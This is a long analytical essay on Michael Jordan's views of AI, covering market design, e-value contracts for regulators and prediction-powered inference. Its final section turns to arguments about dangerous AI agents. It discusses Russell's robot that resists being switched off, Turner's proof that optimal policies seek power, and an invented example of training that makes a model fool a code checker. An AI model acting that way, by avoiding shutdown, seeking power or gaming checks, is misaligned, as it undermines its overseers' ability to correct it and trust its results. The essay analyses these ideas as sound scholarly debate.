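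Benjamin Recht, another Berkeley computer scientist, had complained about missing principles a few months before Jordan's essay. In December 2017 he and Ali Rahimi, then at Google, received a prize for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, which the two published on Recht's blog as *Reflections on Random Kitchen Sinks*, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. Alchemists had real successes, including dyes and glass, but also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi and Recht thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs but not for health care or public debate.

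Recht's research supports this complaint. In 2018 he, Horia Mania and Aurelia Guy took a standard set of tests in which simulated robots learn to walk, and compared the leading reinforcement-learning methods with a very simple one. The simple method made small random changes to a controller and moved it towards the changes that worked. It matched the leading methods on these tests and needed at least 15 times less computation than the fastest one. The result shows that researchers had adopted complicated methods without checking what the simple one could do, but not that the complicated methods are useless.

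In a survey the same year, *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht treats danger as an engineering problem. A learning system connected to the physical world can behave in ways its designers did not foresee, and he looks for ways to limit this in control theory, which engineers already use to keep machines stable. Jordan looks for solutions there too, but also in economics.

### The published replies

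The Harvard Data Science Review published Jordan's essay in its first issue in 2019, with eleven comments and a rejoinder. Jordan adopted the phrase "recycled intelligence" from the Stanford statistician David Donoho. In passages that Conversable Economist quotes, Donoho uses it to describe software that reuses records of people's decisions in a task to make new decisions that score as well as theirs. He warned that this could give systematically wrong answers. A spellchecker, for example, is as likely to add memorable mistakes to a careful speller's work as to improve it. Donoho's idea is close to Gopnik's idea of imitation, though he came to it from statistics.

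Donoho also denied that recycled intelligence counts as augmentation, because it adds nothing to the range of things that people can do. Whether he is right depends on whether we consider people as a group or individually. Software that learned from human translators does nothing that translators as a group could not do, but it lets a tourist who can't read Japanese understand a Japanese menu, which is augmentation in Jordan's sense.

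In his rejoinder, Jordan accepted Donoho's phrase for supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. He added that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of Go, instead tried vast numbers of moves in a simulator and kept the ones that succeeded. Companies now combine the two methods by training a model on human text and then rewarding it for answers that pass a check. In 2019, Jordan doubted that either method would achieve what McCarthy and Alan Turing had hoped for.

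Another commentator, Brendan McCord, found it hard to imagine any intelligence other than the brain's that could guide researchers. Jordan asked him to picture Martian engineers studying Earth. They might find brains too complicated to copy, but notice that nearly every restaurant in a city has the ingredients it needs every day, although no one is in charge of the supply. Many small decisions, each based on a little information, add up to a system that adapts and has worked for thousands of years. Jordan later based his economic proposals on this idea. It is an incomplete answer to McCord, because the cooks and suppliers who make those decisions have brains, and the Martians would need something to replace them. Jordan replied that many such decisions need very little of a person's mind.

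In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"* (2019), Barbara Grosz supported Jordan's call for an engineering discipline whose systems work as their makers claim. Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on AI for decades, thought he had left out a lesson from history and a crucial part of the engineering challenge. Jordan thought she was returning to an old rivalry between AI and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines. He could not say which camp he belonged to, because neither had taken much interest in statistics or optimization, the fields he believed had made recent progress possible.

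The rejoinder also clarifies the essay's title. Jordan agreed that cheap data, rented computing power and large-scale analysis were revolutionary forces, but he argued that the revolution had not happened in the sense that no one had yet solved the problems these forces had created.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson answered Jordan's essay with one of his own, *AI: Nope, the revolution is here*, and in June 2021 they debated the question. Hanson agreed that researchers were building systems without understanding them, but he thought Jordan gave too little weight to the fact that the systems worked.

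One of his examples was translation. At a conference in about 2017, Google researchers had shown him translation software with excellent results, and told him that they knew little about syntax and did not really work with a linguist. Jordan said he did not expect the software to be very successful in the real world. Hanson replied, correctly, that people were already using it. Later language models learned to translate many languages without explicit rules of grammar.

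His other main example was a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM. At first it learned from games against Tesauro, which limited how good it could become. Tesauro then had two networks play each other for about a month, and the resulting program beat him in ways he could not explain. Hanson concluded that useful abilities can emerge from training without anyone designing them.

Jordan called DeepMind's game-playing systems a "parlour trick" with beautiful mathematics underneath. He admired the company's work on predicting protein shapes much more, but refused to call it AI. He saw it as good engineering that combined optimization with biological knowledge.

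This reply makes his position hard to test. If every success counts as engineering and only the failures count as human-imitative AI, then human-imitative AI can never succeed. Jordan has a reasonable basis for the distinction here, since no human predicts protein shapes by thinking about them. But the 2020 version of DeepMind's protein software relies heavily on attention, a technique researchers had developed for machine translation. So work on a human skill helped solve a problem in biology, which is how supporters of human-imitative AI had said progress would come.

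### What general-purpose chatbots changed

ChatGPT appeared four years after Jordan's essay. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) argues that the models behind such chatbots belong fully to the machine-learning tradition, because developers still adjust the settings of a large predictive system step by step. In his view the new element was the data, an enormous amount of human language. Fluent output made the software look like a person, and companies went back to calling their work AI.

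He objects even more to artificial general intelligence as a goal. He described it to Machine Learning Street Talk as "a PR term" that distorts research and confuses young people, who come to think they must be either exuberant or alarmed. When he asks AI researchers what they want to achieve, they often say only that an intelligent machine will solve people's problems. A bridge engineer, by contrast, knows what the bridge has to carry. His argument is about which goals are useful, so it would apply even if such a machine were only a few years away.

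His record is weakest on how near such a machine might be. In 2018 he wrote that researchers were still very far from human-imitative AI. The open problems he listed included finding causes and giving language software a grasp of meaning and reasoning. The following year he predicted a "public relations spectacle" in which companies would claim to have solved the Turing test, where a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He wanted the field to retire the test because it rewarded fakery.

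The claims Jordan had expected came, but with better evidence than he had anticipated. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. In 2026 Jordan accepted that chatbots have solved the old problem, if the Turing test defines it. The mathematical proofs and causal-learning results of 2026 have also gone a long way towards solving the problems he raised about reasoning and causes.

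Jordan's list also includes the handling of uncertainty, and that item has held up better. He cites research finding that language models are systematically overconfident. He suspects that their careful-sounding language comes from the people who wrote the training text, because a model can reproduce a doctor's "probably" without having weighed any evidence.

Jordan's claim that imitating humans would not produce tools that augment human abilities looks mostly wrong. Developers trained large models to continue human text, which is a form of imitation, and people use them to translate, write programs and search for information. In May 2026 he still called an AI secretary that whispers advice a "dumb" business model and predicted that people would switch it off. Hundreds of millions of people already used chatbots every week, though chatbots are less intrusive than the assistant he described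 because people choose when to consult them.

The idea of an artificial chemist is also harder to dismiss now that several companies are openly trying to build artificial researchers. But Jordan said in the same interview that AI would make mathematicians faster, not put them out of work. He would still start with the factory, because it also needs a site, suppliers and permission to operate.

Jordan was closer to right about infrastructure. No country has the health system he described in 2018. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, and each car mostly steers itself through ordinary traffic, without anything like the air-traffic control he expected. But the companies that run them depend on detailed maps, remote staff and fleet maintenance, so they had to build much more than a car that can drive itself.

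A good chatbot could now do much of what Jordan did after the ultrasound. If someone gave it the geneticist's figure and asked where it came from, it could find the British study and point out that a sharper scanner might produce more false alarms. But someone would have to ask, as Jordan did and thousands of other parents presumably did not. The chatbot would also need the resolution of both scanners, which it could get only if the researchers and the hospital had recorded it.

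## How Jordan would design AI systems as markets

In his July 2025 paper, Jordan argues that engineers should design AI systems as markets, so that people who hold useful data or skills gain something by contributing them. A hospital, for example, otherwise has little reason to record its scanner's resolution in a form that outsiders could use, because the work costs money and mostly benefits patients elsewhere, and a better chatbot would not change that. The paper is short and mostly verbal, but it relies on mathematical work that he and his colleagues published between 2022 and 2024. They modelled the trade in personal data, designed contracts for regulators who know less than the companies they regulate, and found a way to correct a model's predictions with a small number of checked cases.

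### A chatbot as a crowd

Jordan describes talking to a chatbot as an indirect exchange with the vast number of people who wrote its training text. Where their contributions agree, the model can form useful general patterns, which strengthens the illusion that a person is answering. He thinks it is just as valid to compare a language model to a culture as to a person, since a culture also stores stories and opinions and can even have a personality. Gopnik and Farrell say much the same, but Jordan is more interested in what the writers get out of the exchange. He complains that internet markets fail to reward creators or to treat data as a good with a price.

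He also thinks that researchers misjudge intelligence when they study one individual at a time. Suppose a maze has food on the left two times in three and on the right otherwise. A mouse that always goes left finds food on 67% of its trials. Real mice, and people in similar experiments, tend to go left only about two-thirds of the time, a habit called probability matching. Such a mouse finds food only 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of the time, or about 56%, so it seems to be making a mistake.

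Suppose that 30 mice enter a maze with 20 portions of food on the left and ten on the right. If every mouse goes left, they share 20 portions and leave ten uneaten. If each mouse goes left with probability two-thirds, about 20 go left and ten go right, so each gets roughly one portion. No mouse could do better by always going left, because the food per mouse is the same on both sides. Jordan finds it appealing to think that evolution produced the habit for this reason, an explanation that Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo proposed in 2011.

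Jordan worries about self-driving cars that do not coordinate. If every car takes the fastest street, that street becomes slow, and testing one car at a time would not reveal the problem.

Groups can also remove uncertainty that individuals face. Someone who forages for fruit may find none on a given day, but once her town has a fruit market, she can count on a supply and perhaps open a pastry shop. Jordan therefore calls markets intelligent, and says they were intelligent before computers existed.

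Markets do not always produce good results, so Jordan wants to design them, using a branch of economics called mechanism design. Game theory predicts what self-interested people will do under given rules, while mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and works out rules that will produce it. When two children share a cake, for example, a parent can get equal pieces by letting one child cut and the other choose. The parent doesn't need to measure the cake or make the children less greedy. Similarly, Jordan writes that people's goals "are to be understood and respected, not designed".

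Designing AI systems as markets requires computer science, economics and statistics together, and Jordan complains that universities combine them only in pairs. Machine learning combines computer science with statistics, econometrics combines statistics with economics, and algorithmic game theory combines economics with computer science.

### Paying musicians

Online shops and streaming services use recommendation systems, which suggest products to people based on what similar people have chosen. Jordan objects that money plays no part in the recommendation itself. In music, he says, the platform earns money from subscriptions or advertising, has little incentive to share it with musicians, and has a strong incentive to replace them with AI-generated music.

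His alternative has three parties. Musicians want listeners and an income, listeners want music they like, and brands want songs that suit their image and reach the right customers.

1. A recommendation system connects musicians with listeners, as on existing services.
2. When a brand needs a song, another trained model suggests one by a particular artist, and the brand pays the artist at that moment.
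3. The system measures how the audience reacts.
4. Other brands see the reaction and can approach the artist if the audience is one they want to reach.

Information about listeners' reactions thus brings the artist more work. The artist gains by making music people respond to, and the brand pays because it gets something it can use.

The company United Masters uses this design. Jordan sits on its board and advised on the design, so he has an interest in its success. He reports that the company has signed more than 1.5 million musicians and that the NBA basketball league, the audio company Bose and the insurer State Farm use their music. He also says that it has created jobs, but the number of sign-ups does not show how many musicians earn a living from it. To judge that, we would need to compare the typical musician's income from brands with the income of similar musicians elsewhere. Conventional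 streaming services also pay royalties, so the difference is one of degree.

### Selling data with noise added

The incentives are harder to align when a company sells information about its own customers. A payment company, for example, can sell advertisers what it learns about people's purchases. Fallah, Jordan and colleagues (2024) used game theory in *On Three-Layer Data Markets* to work out what happens when each party does what is best for itself.

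In this four-stage game, the user wants good services and little loss of privacy. Platforms provide the services, which improve as the platforms learn more about the user. They also earn extra money by selling her data. A buyer, such as an advertiser, wants accurate data at a low price. Platforms can protect the user's privacy by adding random noise to the data before selling it.

1. Each platform decides whether to offer a service and how much noise to add.
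2. The user decides which platforms to join.
3. The platforms set prices for her data.
4. The buyer decides which data to buy.

The researchers solve the game backwards, starting with the buyer's decision, because a sensible platform will anticipate what the user and the buyer do next. They measure information by how much it reduces the average squared error of a guess about the user. In their units, each service is worth ½ to the user, and her privacy loss equals α times the information that reaches the buyer.

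In an invented example, α is 4, every platform holds the same kind of data, and the buyer values each unit of information at 1. If a single platform adds noise with variance σ², the buyer learns 1/(2 + σ²). With no noise, the user would lose 4 × ½ = 2 to gain ½, so she would not join. The platform wants to add as little noise as possible because accurate data sells for more. It therefore chooses a variance of 6, which reduces her loss to 4 × 1/8 = ½, just low enough for her to join. The formulas of Fallah and colleagues also cover the case of two platforms.

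| | One platform | Two platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the noise each platform adds | 6 | 5 |
| Information that reaches the buyer | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| User's gain from the services | 0.5 | 1 |
| User's loss of privacy | 0.5 | 1 |
| User's net gain | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer's total payment | 0.125 | 0.214 |
| Buyer's net gain | 0 | 0.036 |

Competition helps the buyer but not the user. Each platform can charge only for what its data adds to the other platform's data, so the price per platform falls. The user is no better off than if she had joined no platform, because whenever she would gain from joining, a platform can add a little less noise and sell better data without losing her. The researchers prove this for any number of platforms when the user cares enough about privacy and the buyer's valuation is either high or low enough for the game to have an equilibrium.

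This is less encouraging than Jordan's 2025 description of the same market, where he writes that platforms have an incentive to add a meaningful amount of noise because users will shop around for privacy. In the model, platforms have an incentive to add only enough noise to keep the user from leaving. Total welfare rises with the number of platforms, but the platforms and the buyer get all of it.

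The user gains nothing without regulation, and the best rule depends on the platforms' costs. Fallah and colleagues call a platform low-cost if it can cover its costs without selling data, as a payment company or a large retailer might. If all platforms are low-cost, banning data sales is best for the user, who keeps every service and loses no privacy. But a ban drives out platforms that need that income.

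Suppose, in the invented case, that one platform costs 0.3 per user to run and the other costs 0.55. These rules would leave the user with different net gains:

- With no rule, she gains nothing.
- With a ban on data sales, the expensive platform closes and she gains 0.5 from the other.
- If both platforms must add noise with a variance of at least 15, both stay open and she gains about 0.56.
- If the cheap platform may not sell data and the expensive one must add that much noise, she gains about 0.76.

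The researchers prove that the last combination can be best for users when the buyer values data highly. They connect this with a complaint that the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, may have hurt small companies most. They cite a study which found that half as many new apps entered the market after the law took effect.

The model assumes one typical user and one buyer, and that the user knows how much the buyer will learn. Most people don't know how much of their data companies sell, and a user who underestimates it would end up worse off than if she had stayed off the platform. The model also leaves out that one person's data can reveal things about others, which Fallah and colleagues name as a subject for further work. Someone has to check that a platform adds the noise it promises, and Jordan writes that the contract should specify the level of noise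 and that auditors could verify it.

### Contracts that make bluffing unprofitable

Regulators have a similar problem when a company knows more about its product than they do. Jordan imagines an agency that decides which self-driving vehicles may go on sale. It can test the vehicles statistically, as drug regulators do with medicines, but profit-seeking companies choose which vehicles to submit.

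Suppose a company knows that its vehicle is unsafe. The trial costs $10 million, approval would earn the company $1,000 million, and the test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe vehicles. The company's expected profit is 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = $40 million, so it has reason to apply. If approval were worth only $100 million, the company would expect to lose $5 million and would not apply. Whether the test deters companies from submitting unsafe vehicles therefore depends on how much approval is worth.

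The numbers come from a drug example by Bates, Jordan and colleagues in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022). They add that if there were 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and the test passed 80% of the effective ones, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless. A 5% error rate is less reassuring than it sounds because it also affects who applies.

One solution is to limit what the company may earn. With a cap of $200 million, the maker of an unsafe vehicle has an expected profit of 0.05 × 200 − 10 = $0, so on average it gains nothing by submitting it for testing. The maker of a safe vehicle that passes 80% of the time still has an expected profit of 0.8 × 200 − 10 = $150 million.

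#### How e-values generalize the cap

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the vehicle is unsafe. The test above gives an e-value of 20 if the vehicle passes and 0 if it fails, so the average for an unsafe vehicle is 0.05 × 20 = 1. Multiplying the e-value of 20 by the trial's $10 million cost gives the $200 million cap.

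Under the general rule, a company may earn up to L = C × E, where C is the cost of the trial and E is the e-value the trial produces. Its expected profit is at most C × (average of E − 1). If the vehicle is unsafe, the average of E is at most 1, so the expected profit is zero or less. Bates and colleagues also prove the converse, that a contract makes bluffing unprofitable only if every licence it offers is an e-value multiplied by the cost of the trial.

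An e-value does not have to be all or nothing. Suppose an unsafe vehicle makes a serious error on 20% of test drives and a safe one on 10%. The regulator could start at 1, multiply by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 after each drive with an error, and multiply by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 after each drive without one. For an unsafe vehicle the average multiplier is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1, so the result is a valid e-value. After 50 drives, the licence would depend on the number of errors:

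- Ten errors, as we would expect from an unsafe vehicle, give an e-value of about 0.11 and a licence of $1.1 million.
- Five errors, as we would expect from a safe one, give about 6.3 and a licence of $63 million.
- Two errors give about 71 and a licence of $713 million.

This evidence grows quickly with more testing. A safe vehicle that made ten errors in 100 drives would have an e-value of about 39. Bates and colleagues therefore expect that makers of good products could usually test enough to earn nearly all that their market allows, despite the cap.

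The regulator can let the company choose from a menu of all valid e-values. In the simplest case, a company with a good product will pick an all-or-nothing test whose error rate is the cost of the trial divided by the value of the market. With a $10 million trial and a $1,000 million market, that is a 1% test with a licence for the full amount. If a safe vehicle passes this stricter test half the time, the company expects to make $490 million, compared with $150 million under the 5% test. The regulator doesn't need to know the size of the market, because the company takes it into account when choosing.

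The researchers also prove that only these contracts protect a regulator who has no idea how many applicants are bluffing. If bluffing is profitable, the regulator's results become negative once nearly all applicants are bluffers. If it isn't, bluffers stay away and the regulator's worst result is zero. Companies that dislike risk are even less inclined to bluff.

#### Drug approval as a test case

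Bates and colleagues applied this reasoning to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules. They assumed that trials cost $50 million in total and calculated a company's expected gain from submitting a placebo. The last three columns of this table show that gain in millions of dollars if approval is worth $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion.

| Simplified rule | Chance that a placebo passes | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
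|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials must both succeed | 0.0625% | −49 | −44 | +13 |
| One trial must meet a stricter standard | 0.5% | −45 | 0 | +450 |
| Either of two trials may succeed | 4.94% | −1 | +444 | +4,900 |

The usual requirement of two successful trials deters bluffing except for the most profitable drugs, and the loosest rule does not deter it even for a drug worth $10 billion. That rule is looser than normal FDA practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another did not. The researchers worry about proposals to loosen the standard further, some of which would allow error rates of up to 30% for certain drugs.

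Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out much that discourages bluffing in reality, including lawsuits, sceptical insurers and damage to a company's reputation. They analyse the FDA's incentives, but the agency has not adopted their contracts. It does not limit companies' profits, and a law that did so would face strong opposition.

#### What the regulator has to know

The regulator has to know what the trial costs. If the regulator believes it costs $10 million but the company can run it for $5 million, a bluffer with a cap of $200 million expects to gain 0.05 × 200 − 5 = $5 million. The cap also has to cover everything the company gains, because a start-up whose shares jump on the day of approval has profited even if it never sells a vehicle.

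The mathematics also assumes that the company knows whether its product works, but companies seldom know this. Suppose a company thinks its vehicle has a 10% chance of being safe, and that safe vehicles pass 80% of the time and unsafe ones 5%. Under the $200 million cap, it expects to make 0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = $15 million, so it applies. If many companies are in this position, about 36% of the vehicles that pass will be unsafe. Bates and colleagues accept that a rule might need to be stricter than one that only deters deliberate bluffing, but they don't calculate by how much.

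The menu also ties the standard of evidence to profit rather than harm, which is a problem for dangerous products. A vehicle with a market of only $50 million would face a test with an error rate of 10/50 = 20%. That is fine if every maker of an unsafe vehicle knows it is unsafe and stays away, but a company that mistakenly believed its vehicle was safe would have a one in five chance of approval. An agency responsible for public safety would also need to set a minimum standard of evidence.

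Finally, the test results have to be genuine, because the model does not include hidden actions a company could take to affect the outcome. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. Those tests would have produced favorable e-values even though the cars polluted more on the road.

#### Later work on the contracts

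In *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang present the contracts as a way to discourage companies that know they have a placebo, which ordinary testing does not do. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes a menu that combines different test thresholds with different costs and rewards, so that companies' choices reveal some of their private information.

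Two papers from October 2026 bring the theory closer to real trials. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* deals with trials that companies adjust as results arrive. It also discusses a related model in which the regulator pays part of the cost and the company is unsure whether its product works. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* allows for unknown quantities that affect a trial but are not what the regulator wants to know, such as how much patients differ from one another. It traces the basic idea to Aleksey Tetenov, who argued in 2016 that the standard for approval should depend on the cost of the experiment and the benefit of passing.

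### Correcting predictions with a few checked cases

People who use AI systems in a market also need to know how far to trust them. Jordan expects much useful knowledge to stay local, because it is short-lived or its owners want to profit from it. A hospital might use a general model trained elsewhere, but only the hospital knows how its own patients fared. He wants the hospital to correct the model's predictions with its own results, using a method called prediction-powered inference.

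*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for scientists who have many cheap predictions and few expensive measurements. Ignoring the predictions would waste information, but treating them as facts would carry their errors into the results. The method uses the predictions for all cases, then subtracts their average error, which it estimates from the cases that were measured.

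Suppose a model has made predictions f for N unchecked cases, and there are n further cases with both a prediction f and a true outcome Y. To estimate the average outcome:

- The estimate is (average of f over the N unchecked cases) − (average of f − Y over the n checked cases).
- Its standard error is √(s²(f − Y)/n + s²(f)/N), where s²(f − Y) is the variance of the errors and s²(f) is the variance of the predictions.
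- The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

For example, a company might want to know what share of its chatbot's answers are correct. A second model estimates the probability that each of 10,000 answers is correct, and these predictions average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.45. People then check another 200 answers and find that the model's predictions are 0.05 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the errors. The corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57. Its standard error is √(0.2²/200 + 0.45²/10,000) ≈ 0.015, so the margin of error is about 0.03.

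If the company used only the 200 checked answers, and the outcome had a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin would be 1.96 × 0.5/√200 ≈ 0.07. It would have to check more than 1,100 answers to match the corrected estimate's margin. If it trusted the 10,000 predictions without checking, it would report 0.62 with a margin of less than 0.01, and that interval would not contain 0.57.

The method works because the errors vary less than the outcomes do, so a small sample is enough to estimate the average error accurately. The interval is valid however the model makes its predictions, but bad predictions make it wider.

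#### Savings in practice

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on six problems and counted how many checked cases they needed to establish a finding at the 95% level.

| Problem | With predictions | Checked cases alone |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure, using AlphaFold | 316 | 799 |
| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| Gene expression in yeast | 764 | 900 |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 |
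| Health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 |
| Income | 177 | 282 |

In the protein problem, biologists wanted to know whether cells chemically modify proteins more often in the parts that have no fixed shape. Earlier researchers had used predictions from AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein software, to identify those parts. Treating the predictions as facts made the association look much stronger than it was. The corrected method gave a valid answer with 60% fewer checked cases than the classical method, but with only about 15% fewer for gene expression.

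The researchers already had the true answers for all six problems and hid most of them to simulate a shortage. This was a fair way to test the formulas, but it guaranteed that the checked cases were a random sample, which scientists in the field often can't get.

Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians have used the formula for averages for decades, calling it the "difference estimator". They extended it to many other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, and to any machine-learning model.

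#### When it helps and when it fails

The original method can do worse than using the checked cases alone. If the errors in the chatbot example had a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin of error would be about 0.08, compared with 0.07 without the predictions. *PPI++* (2023), by Anastasios Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic, addresses this by adjusting how much weight the predictions get. The weight falls towards zero when the predictions carry no information, so the result is essentially never worse than the estimate from the checked cases alone. But the best weight has to be estimated, and the estimate may be poor when there are very few checked cases. According to a 2025 result for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checked cases. This threshold is 0.07 for 200 checked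 cases and 0.33 for 11.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many later versions of the method. It reports uses in medicine, where researchers estimate how common a disease is from health records and a smaller set of expert diagnoses. Environmental scientists combine satellite images with field surveys. Developers who evaluate language models combine a few human ratings with many ratings by another model.

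The guarantee depends on assumptions, two of which Song and colleagues consider largely untestable. The checked cases have to be representative of the rest. In the chatbot example, suppose the company checked only short answers, and the model's predictions ran 0.15 too high on long ones. If most of the 10,000 answers were long, the true share would be close to 0.47, but the company would still report 0.57 with a margin of 0.03. Using only the checked cases would not help, since they would still be unrepresentative.

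The model also must not have learned from the checked cases. When Song and colleagues reused the training data to correct satellite predictions of house prices, the errors looked smaller than they were and the intervals missed the true value too often. Testers of a commercial language model may not be able to rule out such overlap, because companies rarely disclose everything they train on.

Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method that avoids the problem for researchers who have to train a model themselves. The method splits the checked cases into groups, trains a model on all but one group, and uses the group left out to correct the model's predictions, then repeats this for each group. A proof in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) shows that using predictions for a well-chosen subset of cases can give more precise results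 than using them for all cases. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning a study. Other researchers are working on how to choose which cases to check. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) cites papers from 2025 and 2026 that apply this work to testing AI models.

The hospital in Jordan's ultrasound story needed a check of this kind, but nobody there had the job of doing it. With the invented numbers used earlier for the scanner, the old figure of one in 20 predicts 25 cases of Down syndrome among 500 pregnancies with white spots, but the hospital would have found about five.

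### Participants that are not people

Jordan expects that many participants in future markets will be software. In the data market, both the platforms and the buyers would probably be learning systems. He mentions new roles for people or machines, such as auditors, brokers, forecasters and insurers, and suggests that regulators could use these roles as points of control. He does not give a design for software that acts on its own.

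Under these contracts, a company stays out of the regulator's trial because bluffing would lose it money. But an AI agent that bids or negotiates for a company normally has no money of its own, so the contract influences only the company. That is enough if the agent does what the company wants. If it does not, the company has the same problem with its agent that the regulator had with the company, and fines or lost profits cannot deter the agent.

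## What these views imply for arguments about dangerous AI agents

The agentic-risk argument is about AI agents that do things their owners did not intend, and Jordan's contracts do not constrain such agents. Gopnik and Jordan both think the argument has misled people, but they object to different steps in it.

| Step of the argument | Gopnik and her co-authors | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| The system pursues goals | Deny it for large models, but grant that a future system might | Leaves it open and thinks engineers need not settle it |
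| The goals are not quite what people want | Say little, since they deny that there are goals | Accepts the problem for people and companies, and would handle it with incentives |
| Resources and avoiding shutdown help with most goals | Farrell and Shalizi doubt that models are consistent enough for this to matter | Leaves it alone |
| The system is capable enough to be hard to correct | Deny that more data and computing power will produce such a system | Regards superintelligence as science fiction |

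If Farrell and colleagues are right that large models have no goals, the other steps in the argument about dangerous AI agents describe a machine that does not exist yet. They have few other objections to the argument if they are wrong about this first step.

Jordan can accept the first step, because economists routinely deal with people whose goals they cannot see. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that nobody can explain, or needs to explain, why someone else picked one Airbnb over another. The person only has to be "somewhat predictable" for others to offer options and make plans. He calls "AI safety" a buzzword and thinks what matters is the system engineers build around a model. He also said that people hurt one another without wanting to, by narrowly following their own agendas, which is close to the second step of the argument.

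His approach works best when the designer knows what the other party can do. An airline can set prices for a thousand passengers with different needs because each can only buy a ticket or stay at home. If an agent finds an option the designer never thought of, the mechanism no longer constrains it.

### Does a large model have goals?

Shalizi denies most firmly that language models have goals. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, he allows, half in jest, that someone brought up on cybernetics might find one. If a model generated text forever, its prompt would gradually stop affecting the output, and the model would settle into a fixed pattern of sampling. He adds that this is not the kind of goal people have in mind.

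He is probably right about a model on its own. But a thermometer has no goal either, and it can keep a room at 20 degrees when wired to a furnace. The goal-directed behaviour comes from the feedback loop. Developers now connect models to software that carries out commands and returns the results, so we have to ask whether the whole system keeps working toward the same outcome when something gets in its way.

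Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, argues that AI agents could be dangerous without assuming that they have minds. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so preventing that becomes part of the task, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. The example doesn't show that any existing system behaves this way, but proving that chatbots have no beliefs or desires would not refute the argument.

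Alexander Turner and colleagues put similar reasoning into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified version, a machine can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and reach any of three others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four, staying on is best in three cases out of four. But the proof covers only machines that pursue their goals perfectly, and developers do not pick goals at random. Farrell and Shalizi complain in *AI as Social Technology* that debates within the AI world start from rational agents in strategic competition, and the complaint has some force against this proof.

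#### Training on results

Reinforcement learning moves a model away from the frequencies in its source text and towards whatever scores well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is trained on programming tasks it cannot solve, and that 2% of its attempts happen to fool the automatic checker. If each round of training multiplies the odds of using a method that passes by a factor of seven, the share of attempts that fool the checker rises from 2% to 12.5%, then to 50%, then to 87.5%.

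After three rounds, the developer has a system that usually gets past the checker, although nobody asked for this behavior and no human author had to describe it. This meets the first two steps of the argument.

Shalizi knows that developers can teach a model a distribution different from that of its source text. He thinks the possibilities are huge, and his favourite example is a hobbyist's image generator that draws a fantasy world. Developers use the same freedom when they train a model to succeed at tasks, though the result may still be an altered summary of human writing.

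#### Playing the part of an agent

Farrell and colleagues explain why people mistake models for agents. Stories have always passed on information through invented characters such as Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit, and listeners know that they are not real. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of these characters.

Unlike a fictional character such as Peter Rabbit, an AI model can be given passwords. If a model generates what a determined burglar would do next and software carries it out, the victim suffers the same loss as if a human burglar had given the commands. Shalizi is right that telling a model to "be an agent" only changes its text, but that is little reassurance when the text includes commands.

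Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model can predict a person's writing better if it represents what that person believed and was trying to do. Murray Shanahan and his co-authors described chatbots as role players, an account Farrell found persuasive. They warned that a system playing a character with an instinct for survival could do real harm if it had access to email or a bank account.

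Role play may also limit the danger, because a model can drift from one character to another, which makes a sustained plot less likely. The political scientist Yascha Mounk mentions that models may pick up ideas from the science fiction in their training text. If so, the myths that Gopnik objects to would matter because developers have trained models on them, which is a reason she doesn't give.

#### From tool to agent

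A card catalogue remains a passive tool because nobody can make it fetch the book. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AI developers could avoid much of the danger by building "tool AI", which would give advice and leave people to act on it. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools because they don't have to wait for a person at every step and learn faster by choosing what to look at.

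Gopnik's own research supports the second reason, because adults in the nexiom experiment learned best when they chose their own tests. Companies have since done roughly what Branwen predicted. They released chatbots first, then connected them to browsers, code and other people's computers because customers found them more useful that way.

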